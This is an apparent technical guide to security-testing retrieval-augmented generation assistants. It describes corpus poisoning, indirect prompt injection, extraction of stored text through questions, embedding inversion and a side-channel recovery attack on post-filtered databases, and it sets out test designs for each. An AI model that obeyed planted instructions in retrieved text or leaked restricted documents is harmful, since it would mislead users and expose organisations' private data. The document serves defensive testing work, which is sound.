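# Security Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems: Test Materials, Evidence and the Limits of Testing Before Deployment

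## What a RAG system is and what its security tests are for

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers questions by searching a collection of documents, called the corpus, for relevant passages and giving them to a language model to use in its answer. Retrieval gives the model information that was not in its training data, such as private files or reports of later events, without retraining it. A typical example is an assistant that answers staff questions from company documents.

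The arrangement also gives people new ways to attack the system. Anyone who can get a document into the corpus may influence the answers other people receive, and anyone who can ask questions may learn the contents of documents they have no permission to open. A security evaluation tries to find out which of these attacks users and outsiders can carry out.

### One document and one question

Suppose a company runs such an assistant over its shared drives, wiki and support tickets. One file is a memo about closing the Leeds office, stored in a folder that only six people in the personnel department may open. A warehouse employee asks the assistant what severance the company pays.

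OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* divides the path from document to answer into five stages (ingestion, indexing, retrieval, augmentation and generation). Each stage has its own trust boundary, where data passes between people or components with different permissions. Asking who can read and write data at each stage helps identify these boundaries.

The memo starts as a file that the six people and the drive's administrators can read and edit. Many more people can write to the corpus's other sources. Any employee can edit the wiki, and any customer can put text into the ticket system by sending a complaint. If the assistant also draws on web pages, whoever runs those sites can write to the corpus.

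During ingestion, the next step, a service account fetches the file, a parser extracts the text, and a splitter cuts it into chunks, the passages that the system will later retrieve one by one. The service account has to read every source, so it can read more than the warehouse employee can. The parser may pick up text that a human reader would miss, such as white letters on a white page. Unless the ingestion code copies the folder's access list onto each chunk, no later component has any record that only six people may read the memo.

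An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Many companies could buy this step from an outside provider. Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing RAG*, a risk assessment of the whole pipeline, that such a provider receives the entire dataset. A provider that hosts only the answering model receives just the chunks that the system sends with each question.

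The chunks, their embeddings and their metadata go into a searchable store called the index. The ingestion service writes to it and the retriever reads from it. Database administrators can do both, and anyone with a backup can read that copy. OWASP AI Exchange treats the index as an asset separate from the corpus because someone who can write to the index can change what the system finds without changing any documents. Deleting the memo from the drive does not by itself delete its chunks from the index.

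Now the employee's question arrives. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the retrieval step as a formula. An encoder $E$ produces embeddings of the question $q$ and of each document $D_i$ in a corpus $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ documents, a function $\sigma$ scores how similar the two are, and the retriever $R$ returns the $k$ highest-ranked:

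$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

This formula does not depend on who is asking. The memo discusses severance, so its chunk scores as high for the warehouse employee as it would for the head of personnel. Only a permission filter keeps it from her, and engineers have to add that filter themselves. OWASP AI Exchange notes that the store holding the embeddings rarely enforces the per-document permissions of the original source.

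A template then joins the question, the retrieved chunks and the developers' instructions into one text, the prompt. The prompt now contains text written by the developers, the employee and whoever wrote the retrieved chunks. The employee sees only her question, but the company that hosts the model and anyone with access to the logs can read the whole prompt.

The model generates the answer from this prompt. In the notation of Tran and colleagues, $y = F(q, R(q,\mathcal{D}), P)$, where $F$ is the model and $P$ the developers' instructions. The employee reads the answer, but it can also reach other systems. If her chat window loads a link or an image from the answer, the request may carry data to an outside server. If the model can also send mail or change records, its output goes into those systems as well.

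### The attacks a tester looks for

*Unauthorised retrieval* requires no trickery. The employee asks an ordinary question, the retriever returns the memo's chunk, and she learns about Leeds. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a component with wide permissions that acts for a person with narrower ones. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in which Microsoft Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been removed.

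In *extraction of the corpus through questions*, the attacker uses the chat window to recover stored text, either one record or as much as possible. The question typically has two parts, one that resembles the wanted text so that the retriever fetches it, and one that tells the model to repeat what it received. Some attacks use each leaked chunk to compose the next question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a policy may let a document support an answer and still forbid its release, so extraction can be a breach even where the permission filter works.

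*Recovery of text from embeddings*, or embedding inversion, means reconstructing the original wording from the embeddings in a copy of the index, perhaps a stolen backup. The attacker doesn't need to query the assistant. Some methods use the model that produced the embeddings, and others train a substitute for it. Ammann and colleagues conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the documents.

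*Corpus poisoning* means adding or editing documents so that the system retrieves them and gives the answer an attacker wants. For example, a wiki page with false severance terms would work if it ranked high enough for the retriever to select it and was plausible enough for the model to repeat the terms. The page can mislead everyone who asks about severance until somebody removes it.

An *indirect prompt injection* hides instructions in a document. Because the prompt mixes the developers' instructions with retrieved passages, the model may follow a sentence from a customer's ticket as if it came from the user or the operator. The attacker doesn't need an account on the assistant, only a way to add text to the corpus. The damage depends on what the model can read and do.

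*Denial of answers* makes the system refuse or fail when people ask legitimate questions. A planted document can provoke refusals, while oversized files and queries designed to require heavy computation can exhaust the system's computing resources. Xu and colleagues found that benchmarks seldom focus on denial of answers and mostly include it as one task in a larger poisoning suite, so a tester who relies on published test sets will probably test it too little.

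### Why a test of the language model is not a test of the system

A company that buys its language model cannot rely on the supplier's security tests alone, because those tests examine $F$ with text that the supplier's testers chose. In use, the model receives $R(q,\mathcal{D})$, which depends on the company's own documents, index and permission settings, and the supplier has seen none of these.

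Unauthorised retrieval happens before the model generates any text. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* therefore fails a retriever that returns unauthorised chunks, even if the model does not use them. This seems right, because the chunk is already in the prompt and may also be in a log and on another company's servers. A differently worded question may still lead the model to reveal it.

Defences built into the model have a similar limit. Training a model to resist hidden instructions, or adding a detector for them, can reduce the harm once a bad chunk has reached it. Xu and colleagues note that neither measure alone prevents corpus poisoning, manipulation of retrieval or extraction of private text. They sorted 135 research works by the point in the pipeline where each attack or defence first acts. In 42 of the 64 works on attacks, the attack begins by planting something before retrieval,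 while four of the 56 works on defences cover defences that first act at that stage. These counts show how much known attack work starts upstream of the model, though they reflect what researchers choose to study rather than what attackers do.

Testing the model and the documents separately would not be enough either, because some faults appear only when the two are run together. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, one of the evaluations in the survey, showed that retrieved context can lead to unsafe output even when the model and the documents are each safe on their own.

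A RAG system can have security flaws outside its model. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) reports four issues that the security firm found in an open-source RAG chatbot. They could have caused poisoned output, inaccurate ingestion of documents and denial of service. Prompting the underlying model directly would not have tested the ingestion code. OWASP AI Exchange writes that "The model is not the system", and its testing guide accordingly spreads penetration tests over five layers from ingestion to output.

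### Two meanings of "control"

Security engineers and experimenters use the word "control" differently. The *security control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. The permission filter and a detector for hidden instructions are both security controls. An evaluation control is a condition or procedure in the test that lets the tester attribute a result to the right cause, like the group of patients in a drug trial who do not take the drug.

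A test without evaluation controls can give a misleading result. For example, the company installs a detector that should remove retrieved chunks containing hidden instructions. A tester plants a harmless instruction in a wiki page, asks forty questions on the page's subject, and finds that the model never follows the instruction. The tester reports that the detector stopped all forty attacks. But the parser had discarded the planted text, so no chunk containing it ever entered the index, and the test doesn't show whether the detector would stop a real attack.

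Two additions to the test would have exposed the mistake. The tester could have put a marker string (a unique piece of random text) beside the instruction and searched for it in the trace, the full record of each run, to confirm that the chunk reached the detector. The tester could also have asked the same forty questions with the detector switched off. If the model ignores the instruction in that run too, the first result is not evidence that the detector works.

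The OWASP AI Exchange testing guide prescribes the first of these checks. The tester sends the planted document through the real ingestion pipeline, confirms that the system retrieves it, and only then checks whether the model acts on it. For systems whose models take actions, the guide also calls for confirming that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it. Otherwise, testers cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

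### What the evaluation has to decide

Evaluators can test specific claims about the assistant's security, but not whether it "is secure" in general. One such claim is that in release 4.2, with the index of 1 March and a listed set of permission settings, an employee outside the personnel group cannot make the retriever return any chunk from the personnel folder. This claim specifies a version, an attacker with a certain kind of access, and an event that would refute it. Tests can support the claim but cannot prove it, because no test covers every question an employee might ask.

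Identifying the version under test takes more care for a RAG system than for ordinary software. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a change to the model, the prompt, a retrieval source, a tool or a threshold can invalidate earlier evidence, and advises engineers to version these parts together and retest after a change. A RAG system's documents also keep changing even when its code does not, so identifying the tested system requires recording the state of the index as well as the software version.

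NIST's draft US guide for assessors, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), sets out what to determine when assessing claims about a security control: how far the control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. A control can meet the first two criteria and fail the third. The company's permission filter may run on every route to the index and drop every chunk of the Leeds memo, as designed. If one of the six has pasted the memo's figures into the wiki, the warehouse employee will still get them. A tester who checks only the filter, and not what the employee can learn, will report a success.

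The tester designs the attacks, runs them and collects the results. The reviewer, who may be an auditor, a security approver inside the company or a customer, decides whether the results support the claim. The tester may well work for the developer, since the NIST draft allows both self-assessment and independent third-party assessment. The reviewer has to rely on what the tester hands over. The traces and the run with the detector off let the reviewer tell whether a result of forty blocked attacks out of forty reflects a good detector or a broken parser, which the figure alone does not show.

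## From threat model to test cases and test materials

Testers are usually asked to confirm that the assistant is secure, and rarely receive a claim as exact as the one about release 4.2 and the personnel folder. The tester then starts by writing a threat model, which lists the people who might attack the system, the access each of them has, and what each could steal or damage. OWASP AI Exchange puts this step before any testing. For a RAG system, the threat model covers every source of documents, the steps that turn documents into an index, the retriever, any re-ranker (a second model that reorders the retriever's results), and the rules that should decide which chunks each user can receive.

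AppSec Labs, a security firm that publishes a catalogue of RAG test cases, reduces the attacker's aims to two. The attacker wants either to get their own text into the material the model receives for another user's question, or to make the system retrieve someone else's text for the attacker's question.

### Claims and pass criteria

A testable claim states the access the attacker starts with, the asset at risk, the stage of the pipeline where the attack should fail, and the result that counts as a pass. The kind of test depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with a stolen backup does not query the assistant, so OWASP AI Exchange tests the confidentiality of embeddings without involving the answering model. Naming the stage guards against a pass for the wrong reason, as when a detector seemed to stop forty attacks because a parser had discarded the planted text.

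In this invented example, a company's assistant searches 20,000 documents: 6,000 wiki pages, 11,000 files on a shared drive and 3,000 emails from three shared mailboxes. The company has three permission groups (staff, HR and legal). Everyone belongs to staff, while HR and legal each have restricted areas on the wiki and the drive. The retriever gives the model five chunks per question. Any employee can edit the open wiki pages, and anyone in the world can email the shared mailboxes.

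"The assistant is secure" might become these five claims, one for each layer in OWASP AI Exchange's scheme for penetration tests:

| Layer | Attacker's access | Asset | Pass criterion, fixed before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Can edit wiki pages | Accuracy of answers | None of 10 invisible sentences enters the index; all 10 visible sentences on the same pages do |
| Indexing | Staff account | An HR file, once open to all staff, that HR has deleted | No chunk of the file remains in the index or any cache one hour after deletion |
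| Retrieval | Staff account | HR and legal documents | No HR or legal chunk among the five retrieved in any of 300 runs |
| Prompt assembly | Can edit wiki pages | The developers' instructions | In all 50 runs, planted text stays inside the part of the prompt meant for retrieved text |
| Output | Can edit wiki pages | The asker's conversation | The asker's browser sends no request to the tester's server in 50 runs |

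A real evaluation would have several claims per layer. At the ingestion layer, for instance, AppSec Labs also submits documents that refer to an outside resource and checks whether a request reaches a server the tester controls. The ingestion service often has wider network access than the assistant, so a parser that fetches whatever a document points to could let an outsider into the internal network.

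*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that fixing the criterion before the run stops people from changing what they will accept to suit the results. IMDA still lets testers raise or lower a threshold afterwards if they have evidence and document the change. A reviewer should then get both the old threshold and the new one.

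How strict a test should be depends on the failure it checks for. IMDA describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which has about 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe. A single high-stakes failure, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score. The invented company's retrieval claim belongs in the high-stakes group, because a permission filter compares a user's groups with a document's access list and should give the same result every time. If one HR chunk is retrieved in 300 runs, something is broken. A model that sometimes follows instructions in planted text may not be able to reach zero failures, so the company has to decide in advance what failure rate it would accept and for which kinds of harm.

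OWASP AI Exchange leaves more to judgement. In its procedure for prompt injection, a test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and a test may still pass if the attack succeeds but raises an alert and the response would be fast enough. This is reasonable as risk management, but it lets a company excuse a result it dislikes. Writing down the severity of each foreseeable event before the run removes most of that freedom. The procedure already limits it somewhat by having testers set aside, before the run, the attacks whose risk the company would accept. It also warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome because it seldom occurred in the test.

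### The coverage table

Five claims leave most of the system unexamined. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to define minimum coverage at the start (which sources, retrieval configurations and permission boundaries, and at what scale) and to report whatever they did not test. Its rule is that "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety." For the invented company, the table might look like this at the end of the evaluation:

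| Layer | Wiki | Shared drive | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Tested | Word and PDF tested; **scanned files untested** | **Untested** |
| Indexing | Tested | Tested | **Untested** |
| Retrieval | Tested for all three groups | Tested for all three groups | **Untested** |
| Prompt assembly | Tested | **Untested** | **Untested** |
| Output | Tested | **Untested** | **Untested** |

The email column is empty because the company had no way to copy its shared mailboxes into a test environment. The mailboxes are the only source outsiders can write to, so although email makes up only 15% of the documents, a summary that said "testers covered sources holding 85% of the corpus" would be falsely reassuring. The report should list as a finding that outsiders' text reaches the index by an untested route, and someone at the company should decide whether to disconnect the mailboxes until they can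 be tested.

The two empty cells under the shared drive are less worrying. The tester left them empty because the same template and chat window handle chunks from every source, so the wiki results probably apply to the shared drive. The report must also include this uncertainty, because a template may label wiki pages and files differently. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether forged labels for author, source or date make the system trust a chunk more.

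The table includes scanned files because, unlike ordinary files, they pass through software that recognises letters in an image. A source can contain several ingestion paths, one for each file type or connector, so a single cell marked "tested" may not cover them all. Trail of Bits' audit of Ask Astro found that documents could enter the system inaccurately, which is a reason to examine the ingestion layer closely.

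When time is short, the tester has to choose which cells to fill. OWASP AI Exchange ranks findings by whether an attack crosses a permission boundary, whether it affects one document or a shared source, and what actions the system can take as a result. The same criteria work for planning. The invented company's assistant is internal, and its main risk is that one employee reads another department's documents. IMDA's medical chatbot example therefore needs care, because it suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts could matter less because only the organisation's own people use the chatbot. IMDA still recommends simple tests for internal systems.

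### Seeded documents and marker strings

To test the claims, the tester needs seeded documents, whose contents, location and permissions are known in advance. One might be a memo in the HR folder about a relocation allowance of £4,130 for a fictional depot in Carlisle. Since no other document mentions the depot or the sum, an answer that gives £4,130 must draw on the memo. A real HR file would be a poorer choice because it would expose someone's private data to the tester, and its figures might also appear in a payroll guide that all staff may read. IMDA raises the same problem of overlap for tests of retrieval quality, where the tester has to be satisfied that no other document in the knowledge base could have supplied the answer.

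Seeded documents fail in several ways, most of which produce a false pass. A seeded memo may be so unlike anything employees ask about that the retriever never selects it. Or the tester may write a document that repeats the test question and always ranks first. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends placing some seeded documents where relevance is low, because re-rankers and searches that combine keywords with embeddings can surface unexpected chunks.

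Another cause is a filter that the tester didn't know about. ISC2's *Securing Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems in the Cloud* (2026) describes a manufacturing company whose ingestion workflow scanned each incoming document and either redacted sensitive ones or sent them to a person for review. A seeded memo full of salaries might not get past such a workflow. That would be a good result for the workflow, but the permission filter behind it would remain untested until the tester wrote a memo that got through.

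The timing of a test also matters. Ammann and colleagues describe ingestion as asynchronous, meaning that it runs separately from users' queries. If the company's connector collects new files every night, a tester who saves the memo at noon and asks about it at one o'clock is searching an index that doesn't yet contain it.

Each seeded document contains marker strings, such as "velm-4827-torq". IMDA calls them canary phrases and recommends placing them in a RAG system's sources to test for leakage. They detect leaks more reliably than a general pattern does. In one of OWASP AI Exchange's examples, the tester asks for a person's phone number and then searches the answer for any series of digits. This search would find the number, but it would also match a date or an invented number. A marker string in the answer can only have come from the seeded document, provided the tester has checked that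 the string doesn't already occur in the corpus.

A marker's absence from an answer is weaker evidence than its presence, because the memo's contents can leak without it. A model that paraphrases the memo may give the allowance correctly but leave out the marker, so the tester also has to search the answers for the invented fact. An output filter may remove the marker because it resembles a password but let the rest of the memo through. If the splitter cuts the memo into four chunks, a marker at the top identifies only the first. Putting a different marker in each paragraph solves this problem and also shows which paragraph leaked.

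Markers can distort test results. IMDA warns that they can affect a system's performance or behaviour and advises using them sparingly. A random string slightly changes a chunk's embedding, which may move the chunk up or down the ranking, and an odd code in the text may affect the model's response. A quick way to check the effect on ranking is to ingest a few seeded documents with and without markers, in separate copies of the index, and compare their ranks.

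### Why a seeded document must take the real route

The tester should put the seeded text through the real ingestion pipeline, as OWASP AI Exchange prescribes. Pasting it into the prompt is much quicker but skips the parser, the redaction step, the splitter, the access list, the retriever and any filter on retrieved chunks, so the tester learns nothing about them. The text should also enter by a route open to a real attacker, such as a wiki edit, an upload to the shared drive, a comment on a ticket or a page that a crawler visits.

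The shortcut can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose the pasted text makes the model give false advice. In production, the text would first have to be retrieved. If the splitter makes ten chunks from an average document, the company's index holds about 200,000 chunks, and a planted chunk must rank in the top five to reach the model. The tester would then report a weakness that an attacker might be unable to exploit. The tester could also miss a real weakness, because text pasted into the chat window becomes part of the user's message. The model may treat instructions there differently from instructions in retrieved text, and a filter on the chat window may block them even though no filter checks the documents.

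Sometimes the real route isn't available, as with the company's mailboxes. Where end-to-end ingestion is hard to reproduce, IMDA allows a tester to insert text that approximates how a poisoned document would appear to the application. OWASP AI Exchange, in its general procedure for prompt injection, describes a dedicated testing interface that is closer to the real route, because the attack passes through the same filters and insertion steps as untrusted data. Either is better than no test, and simulated text is a sensible way to find out why a model follows planted instructions. But the result covers only prompt assembly and the model, so the ingestion, indexing and retrieval cells under "Email" in the coverage table would stay empty.

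### Test accounts, questions and expected results

The tester needs at least one account for each permission group. The staff account tries to retrieve the HR memo. The HR account asks the same questions and should succeed, because if nobody can retrieve the memo, the staff account's failure is not evidence that the permission filter works. A second staff account is also useful. AppSec Labs uses a pair of accounts to check whether the cache stores answers by question alone, which would make the assistant give one person's answer to the next person who asked the same question.

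Test accounts give misleading results when their access rights differ from those of real accounts. An administrator in a hurry may give the staff test account extra rights, which produces false alarms. Giving it too few rights is a harder mistake to notice. A new account belongs to only one group, whereas an employee of eight years has picked up project folders, individually shared files and membership of nested groups. Copying the memberships of a few actual employees makes the test more realistic.

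OWASP AI Exchange recommends querying the retriever directly with different users' credentials, so some tests also need an account on the index itself. In the system ISC2 describes, only ingestion and retrieval services, not human users, could access the document repository. Under a rule like that, the tester needs a temporary exception, with a record of who granted it and when it ended.

Test questions are either harmless, such as how to book leave, or adversarial. There are two reasons to include harmless questions. First, an assistant that refuses every request would leak nothing and so pass a leakage test, which is why IMDA pairs its leakage tests with a set of legitimate requests. Second, routine use can trigger data leakage just as adversarial inputs can, according to *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, an adaptation of the Starter Kit by Singapore's AI safety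 institute (AISI).

For adversarial questions, OWASP AI Exchange starts from published attack collections, adapts them to the system, and then varies their wording, encoding and format. Adapting them is the most worthwhile step. IMDA reports on how the British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a fact-checking service on WhatsApp. The testers used 300 samples from one public benchmark and 100 from another for a first impression. They then wrote 386 prompts of their own, because the public sets could not reflect the particular ways people mislead each other on WhatsApp. In another of IMDA's cases, the safeguards on a manufacturer's internal chatbot worked in English but failed in Chinese. A company with bilingual staff would have missed this if it had tested only in English.

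Probably the most common mistake testers make when writing questions about a restricted document is to keep it open and copy its phrases. The retriever then finds the document easily, and the test provides little evidence about vaguer questions. AppSec Labs advises varying the phrasing so that retrieval depends on content rather than on an identifier such as a file name. For the Carlisle memo, a tester might name the depot in one question, ask what the company pays people who move in another, and write a third as an employee who has heard a rumour about the north-west.

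IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. The invented company could ask 30 questions about HR matters and 30 about legal ones, five times each, to get the 300 runs in its retrieval claim. It could also ask 100 harmless questions. More prompts don't always mean more coverage, because rewordings of a question still mostly test that question. In another of IMDA's cases, testers used a language model to turn 68 seed questions into 680 adversarial prompts, an average of ten per question.

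IMDA also says that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but that is far too few prompts. If each prompt fails independently with that probability, the chance that 10,000 prompts produce at least one failure is $1-0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take roughly 92,000 prompts.

Every combination of question and account needs an expected result, written before the run. For the staff account and the Carlisle question, it might be that no chunk of the memo is retrieved, that the answer contains neither the sum nor a marker, and that the answer doesn't mention the memo's existence. The last condition is easy to forget, but AppSec Labs counts a refusal that names the restricted source as a sign of a broken boundary. For the HR account, the expected result is that the memo's chunk is among the five retrieved and the answer gives £4,130.

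If the tester exports the list of permitted documents from the index, the test can miss permission errors. The index stores permissions beside the chunks, so if the ingestion code copied a folder's access list wrongly, the export will contain the same mistake and the test will miss it. OWASP AI Exchange compares retrieval with the permissions in the source system, which here means the wiki and the drive.

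Scores designed for retrieval quality can also mislead in a security test. IMDA recommends precision and recall for retrieval. Precision is the share of retrieved material that should have been retrieved, and recall is the share of material that should have been retrieved that was. If the staff account gets four useful chunks and one from the HR folder, precision is 80%, which is respectable for a search engine, but the HR chunk contradicts the company's retrieval claim.

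### Production settings, the index snapshot and the manifest

OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the system's own interface so that the same filters apply. Small differences can greatly change a result. If the test index holds 500 documents instead of 20,000, a planted page has far less competition for a place among the five retrieved chunks, and corpus poisoning looks easier than it is. If the test system retrieves ten chunks instead of five, leaks and the retrieval of planted text both become more likely. If an engineer switches off a slow filter to speed up testing, the results no longer apply to the production system.

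An exact copy isn't always possible. For example, the company may not want real HR files in a test environment. The tester can then replace them with invented files that are similar in number, length and subject. The report should describe any remaining differences and include a guess at the direction in which they skew the result.

A live index keeps changing as employees write new pages, so two runs a day apart may search different corpora. To prevent this, the tester freezes the index by taking snapshots. The tester first takes a snapshot of the clean index, then ingests the seeded documents by the ordinary route, takes a second snapshot, and runs the questions against it. The clean snapshot is also useful for comparison runs without the seeded documents.

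A snapshot of the index may not capture everything that affects the results. If the retriever looks up group memberships in a live staff directory for each question, results can change even though the index is frozen. Caches may also hold answers from before the freeze. Keeping the stored index files is safer than rebuilding the index from the same documents, because many vector databases use approximate search, whose results can depend on the order in which chunks were added. The claim about deletion can't be tested on a frozen index, because the test needs an index that still receives updates.

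The manifest records the versions of the answering model, the embedding model, the parser, the splitter and the prompt template, along with the number of chunks retrieved, the filter settings and the permission export. It also gives a hash for every file, including the snapshots, the seeded documents and the question set. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character is altered. A reviewer can recompute it to check whether the file is the one the tester used.

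A script that fills in the manifest from the running system's settings is more reliable than a person who types them from memory. A hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not that the production system uses it. If the company rents its model from a provider, it has no model file to hash, and the provider may update the model without changing its name. The manifest should therefore give the most specific version the provider offers and the date of each run.

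### Keeping test material out of the live corpus

If the Carlisle memo is placed in the live corpus, someone in HR may believe its false contents. A page with planted instructions is worse, because it affects every colleague whose question retrieves it. AppSec Labs requires the operator's consent before it plants anything, and asks to run poisoning tests on an index outside production that the operator can rebuild afterwards.

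For the invented company, this means a copy of the index and separate connectors that read copies of the wiki and the drive. The tester needs to check the connectors before adding the first document, because a two-way synchronisation job could copy test pages back to the originals. The tester also keeps a register of every seeded document, with its location, its markers and the date by which it must be removed.

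If a test can only run in production, the tester can put the seeded documents in a folder that only the test accounts can open and agree a time window with the operator. The folder protects employees, but the test can then no longer show whether a planted page would reach other users. This protection also depends on the permission filter, which may be the control under test, so the documents must contain only harmless text in case the filter fails.

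Testers remove planted pages from the source first, because a page left in the wiki will return to the index at the next ingestion. OWASP AI Exchange has testers confirm that a deleted document also disappears from the index and any retrieval cache, which is easy to check by searching for each marker string. The tester also searches the logs and any dataset the company builds from past conversations. Backups may keep copies for months, and restoring one could bring a planted page back, so the register has to be kept after the test ends. The next evaluation should use new markers, because an old marker in an answer could be left over from the previous round.

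### Testing components as well as outputs

IMDA distinguishes output testing, which treats the application as a black box and assesses its answers, from component testing, which examines the parts inside it. A tester can examine a component in isolation or run the system with and without it. IMDA recommends component tests mainly for finding the cause of poor outputs, but also when outputs look fine, because a system may give the right answer even though it retrieved irrelevant documents.

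OWASP AI Exchange's RAG tests examine the retriever separately from the model from the start. They differ most clearly from IMDA's tests on access control. IMDA suggests marking a few records in the knowledge base as confidential and trying to induce the application to quote them. A tester who reads only the answers will record a pass whenever the retriever returns a forbidden chunk but the model doesn't reveal it. OWASP AI Exchange counts that as a retriever failure, so its procedure is better for supporting a security claim. However, IMDA does list unauthorised retrieval among the faults to look for, and its tests of retrieval quality already log what the retriever returned. Checking that log against the permissions would remove most of the difference between the two procedures.

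The IMDA and OWASP AI Exchange documents differ largely because they have different purposes. IMDA covers safety and reliability in general and says that its guidance on indirect prompt injection is meant to inform security testing rather than replace it. It leaves caches and storage largely to other guidance, but it says much more than OWASP AI Exchange about building question sets, choosing thresholds and deciding who or what should grade the answers. A tester could reasonably use the layers and the planting procedure from OWASP AI Exchange and follow IMDA on how to design the question sets.

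Anyone who uses the Starter Kit should check the edition. Version 1.0, dated January 2026, covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A draft was open for public consultation until 25 June 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, which document the ready-made tests in its open-source toolkit, list four risks and omit bias in decision making, so they may follow the earlier text. The omission matters little for a security evaluation, but if a report cites "the Starter Kit" without a version, the reviewer cannot tell which guidance the tester followed.

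## Testing access control, deletion and data leakage

A tester can check permissions before the language model generates any text. The tester sends a question to the retriever from the staff account and looks up the source of every returned chunk in the wiki or on the drive. The test fails if any chunk comes from a document that staff may not open. The tester then repeats the test with the same question from the HR and legal accounts.

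The chunk counts as a leak even if the model doesn't repeat it, partly because it may resurface later. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems, points out that when a system stores prompts and answers, later answers to another user may refer to them.

*Securing the Agent* (2026), which covers systems that several organisations share, reports that a retriever with no permission check leaked one organisation's data to another in 98–100% of attempts. Occasional faults are much harder to find. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated the bugs that occur when application code filters the results, and 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked data. None did when the database filtered the rows. The 0.2% depends on which bugs the simulation included, but at that rate the invented company's 300 runs would have a 55% chance of finding no leaks.

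### Filtering before or after the search

Engineers can apply the permission filter before the similarity search, so that the retriever ranks only what the user may read. They can also apply it afterwards, so that the retriever ranks everything and the filter then drops the forbidden chunks. If $P$ removes whatever the user may not read from the corpus $\mathcal{D}$, the two designs return

$$\mathrm{Top}_k(P(\mathcal{D})) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\mathrm{Top}_k(\mathcal{D})).$$

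Suppose three of the five chunks closest to the warehouse employee's severance question come from HR files she may not read. Filtering by permission before the search gives her the five closest chunks she may read, while filtering after it leaves her with only two, which could lead her to suspect that hidden documents exist. Neither list contains a forbidden chunk, so a tester who looks only at the final list will pass both designs.

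*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as insufficient alone, because the index has already returned the forbidden chunk and only one filter keeps it from the model. Its example filters before and after the search, and keeps the most restricted class of data in a separate part of the index. The tester should therefore record the list of chunks before and after the last filter. Making that filter time out would also show whether the system then returns nothing or everything.

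Filtering results after a search can leak information even when the final list is correct. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, attacked databases that run each query over all the data and then remove what the user may not see. In the PostgreSQL database, queries took longer when they matched hidden rows, because the database checked permissions on each match. The researchers recovered hidden values, and then whole records, by asking whether any value fell within a range and halving the range each time. In the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, relevance scores depended on statistics from the whole collection, including hidden documents. The researchers used those scores to recover words and, in some cases, approximate text.

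Their case studies don't cover embedding search. An employee with only a chat window also has little control over the query and sees no scores. The risk is greater if the assistant also uses keyword search or if employees can query the index through a search page. The tester can check for it by searching for a word that occurs only in a hidden seeded document and a word that occurs in no document, then comparing the response times and scores.

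Filtering first also has a drawback. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites work by Chronis and colleagues showing that filters violate the assumptions behind approximate search, so the retriever may miss chunks it should find. This mostly affects retrieval quality, but it can also hide a security fault. If the search happens to miss an HR chunk, the result looks the same as if the filter had blocked it.

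### What a tester can check in full

Testers can avoid this problem by requesting every chunk by its identifier instead of searching. The invented company has three permission groups and 20,000 documents, so there are 60,000 pairs of group and document. A script can test every pair for one snapshot of the index by requesting each of the roughly 200,000 chunks under each group's account and comparing the results with permissions exported from the wiki and the drive. This takes about 600,000 lookups.

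The script will find chunks that a group can read but shouldn't, and chunks that a group is wrongly blocked from reading. The blocked chunks leak nothing, but they deserve attention because they suggest that the ingestion code copies access lists incorrectly. The script may also find chunks whose source document no longer exists.

Long-serving employees rarely have the rights of just one group, so the tester can instead list every distinct combination of access rights that employees actually have. Even 400 combinations would produce only 8 million pairs, which a script can handle.

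The full check covers only permissions as they stood on the day of the snapshot. A lookup by identifier may run through different code from a search, so the tester has to confirm that both use the same filter. Questions also exercise parts of the system that lookups skip, such as the keyword search, the re-ranker, the cache and the memory of earlier conversation turns. Nobody can list every question an employee might ask, so the tester can only sample them, and the retrieval claim still needs its 300 runs.

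Neither check will detect errors in the source permissions. If someone in HR saves a salary list in an open folder, an index that follows the folder's permissions will let all staff read it. Bodea and colleagues note that employees often put personal details into documents without realising that a RAG system will later index them. Searching the chunks open to all staff for salaries, home addresses and medical terms will find some of these cases.

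### Revoked access, corrections and deletions

Permissions and documents change after ingestion, and the system's copies may not be updated to match. The useful measure is the time to removal, from the change in the source until no part of the system returns the old text or applies the old access right.

To measure how long a change to the source takes to reach the system, the tester first asks a question that retrieves the seeded document, which confirms that the document is in the index and fills any cache. The tester then changes the source, notes the time, and repeats the question and the lookups by identifier every minute. The tester should keep polling for a while after the first clean result, because a second copy of the index may lag behind and return the document again.

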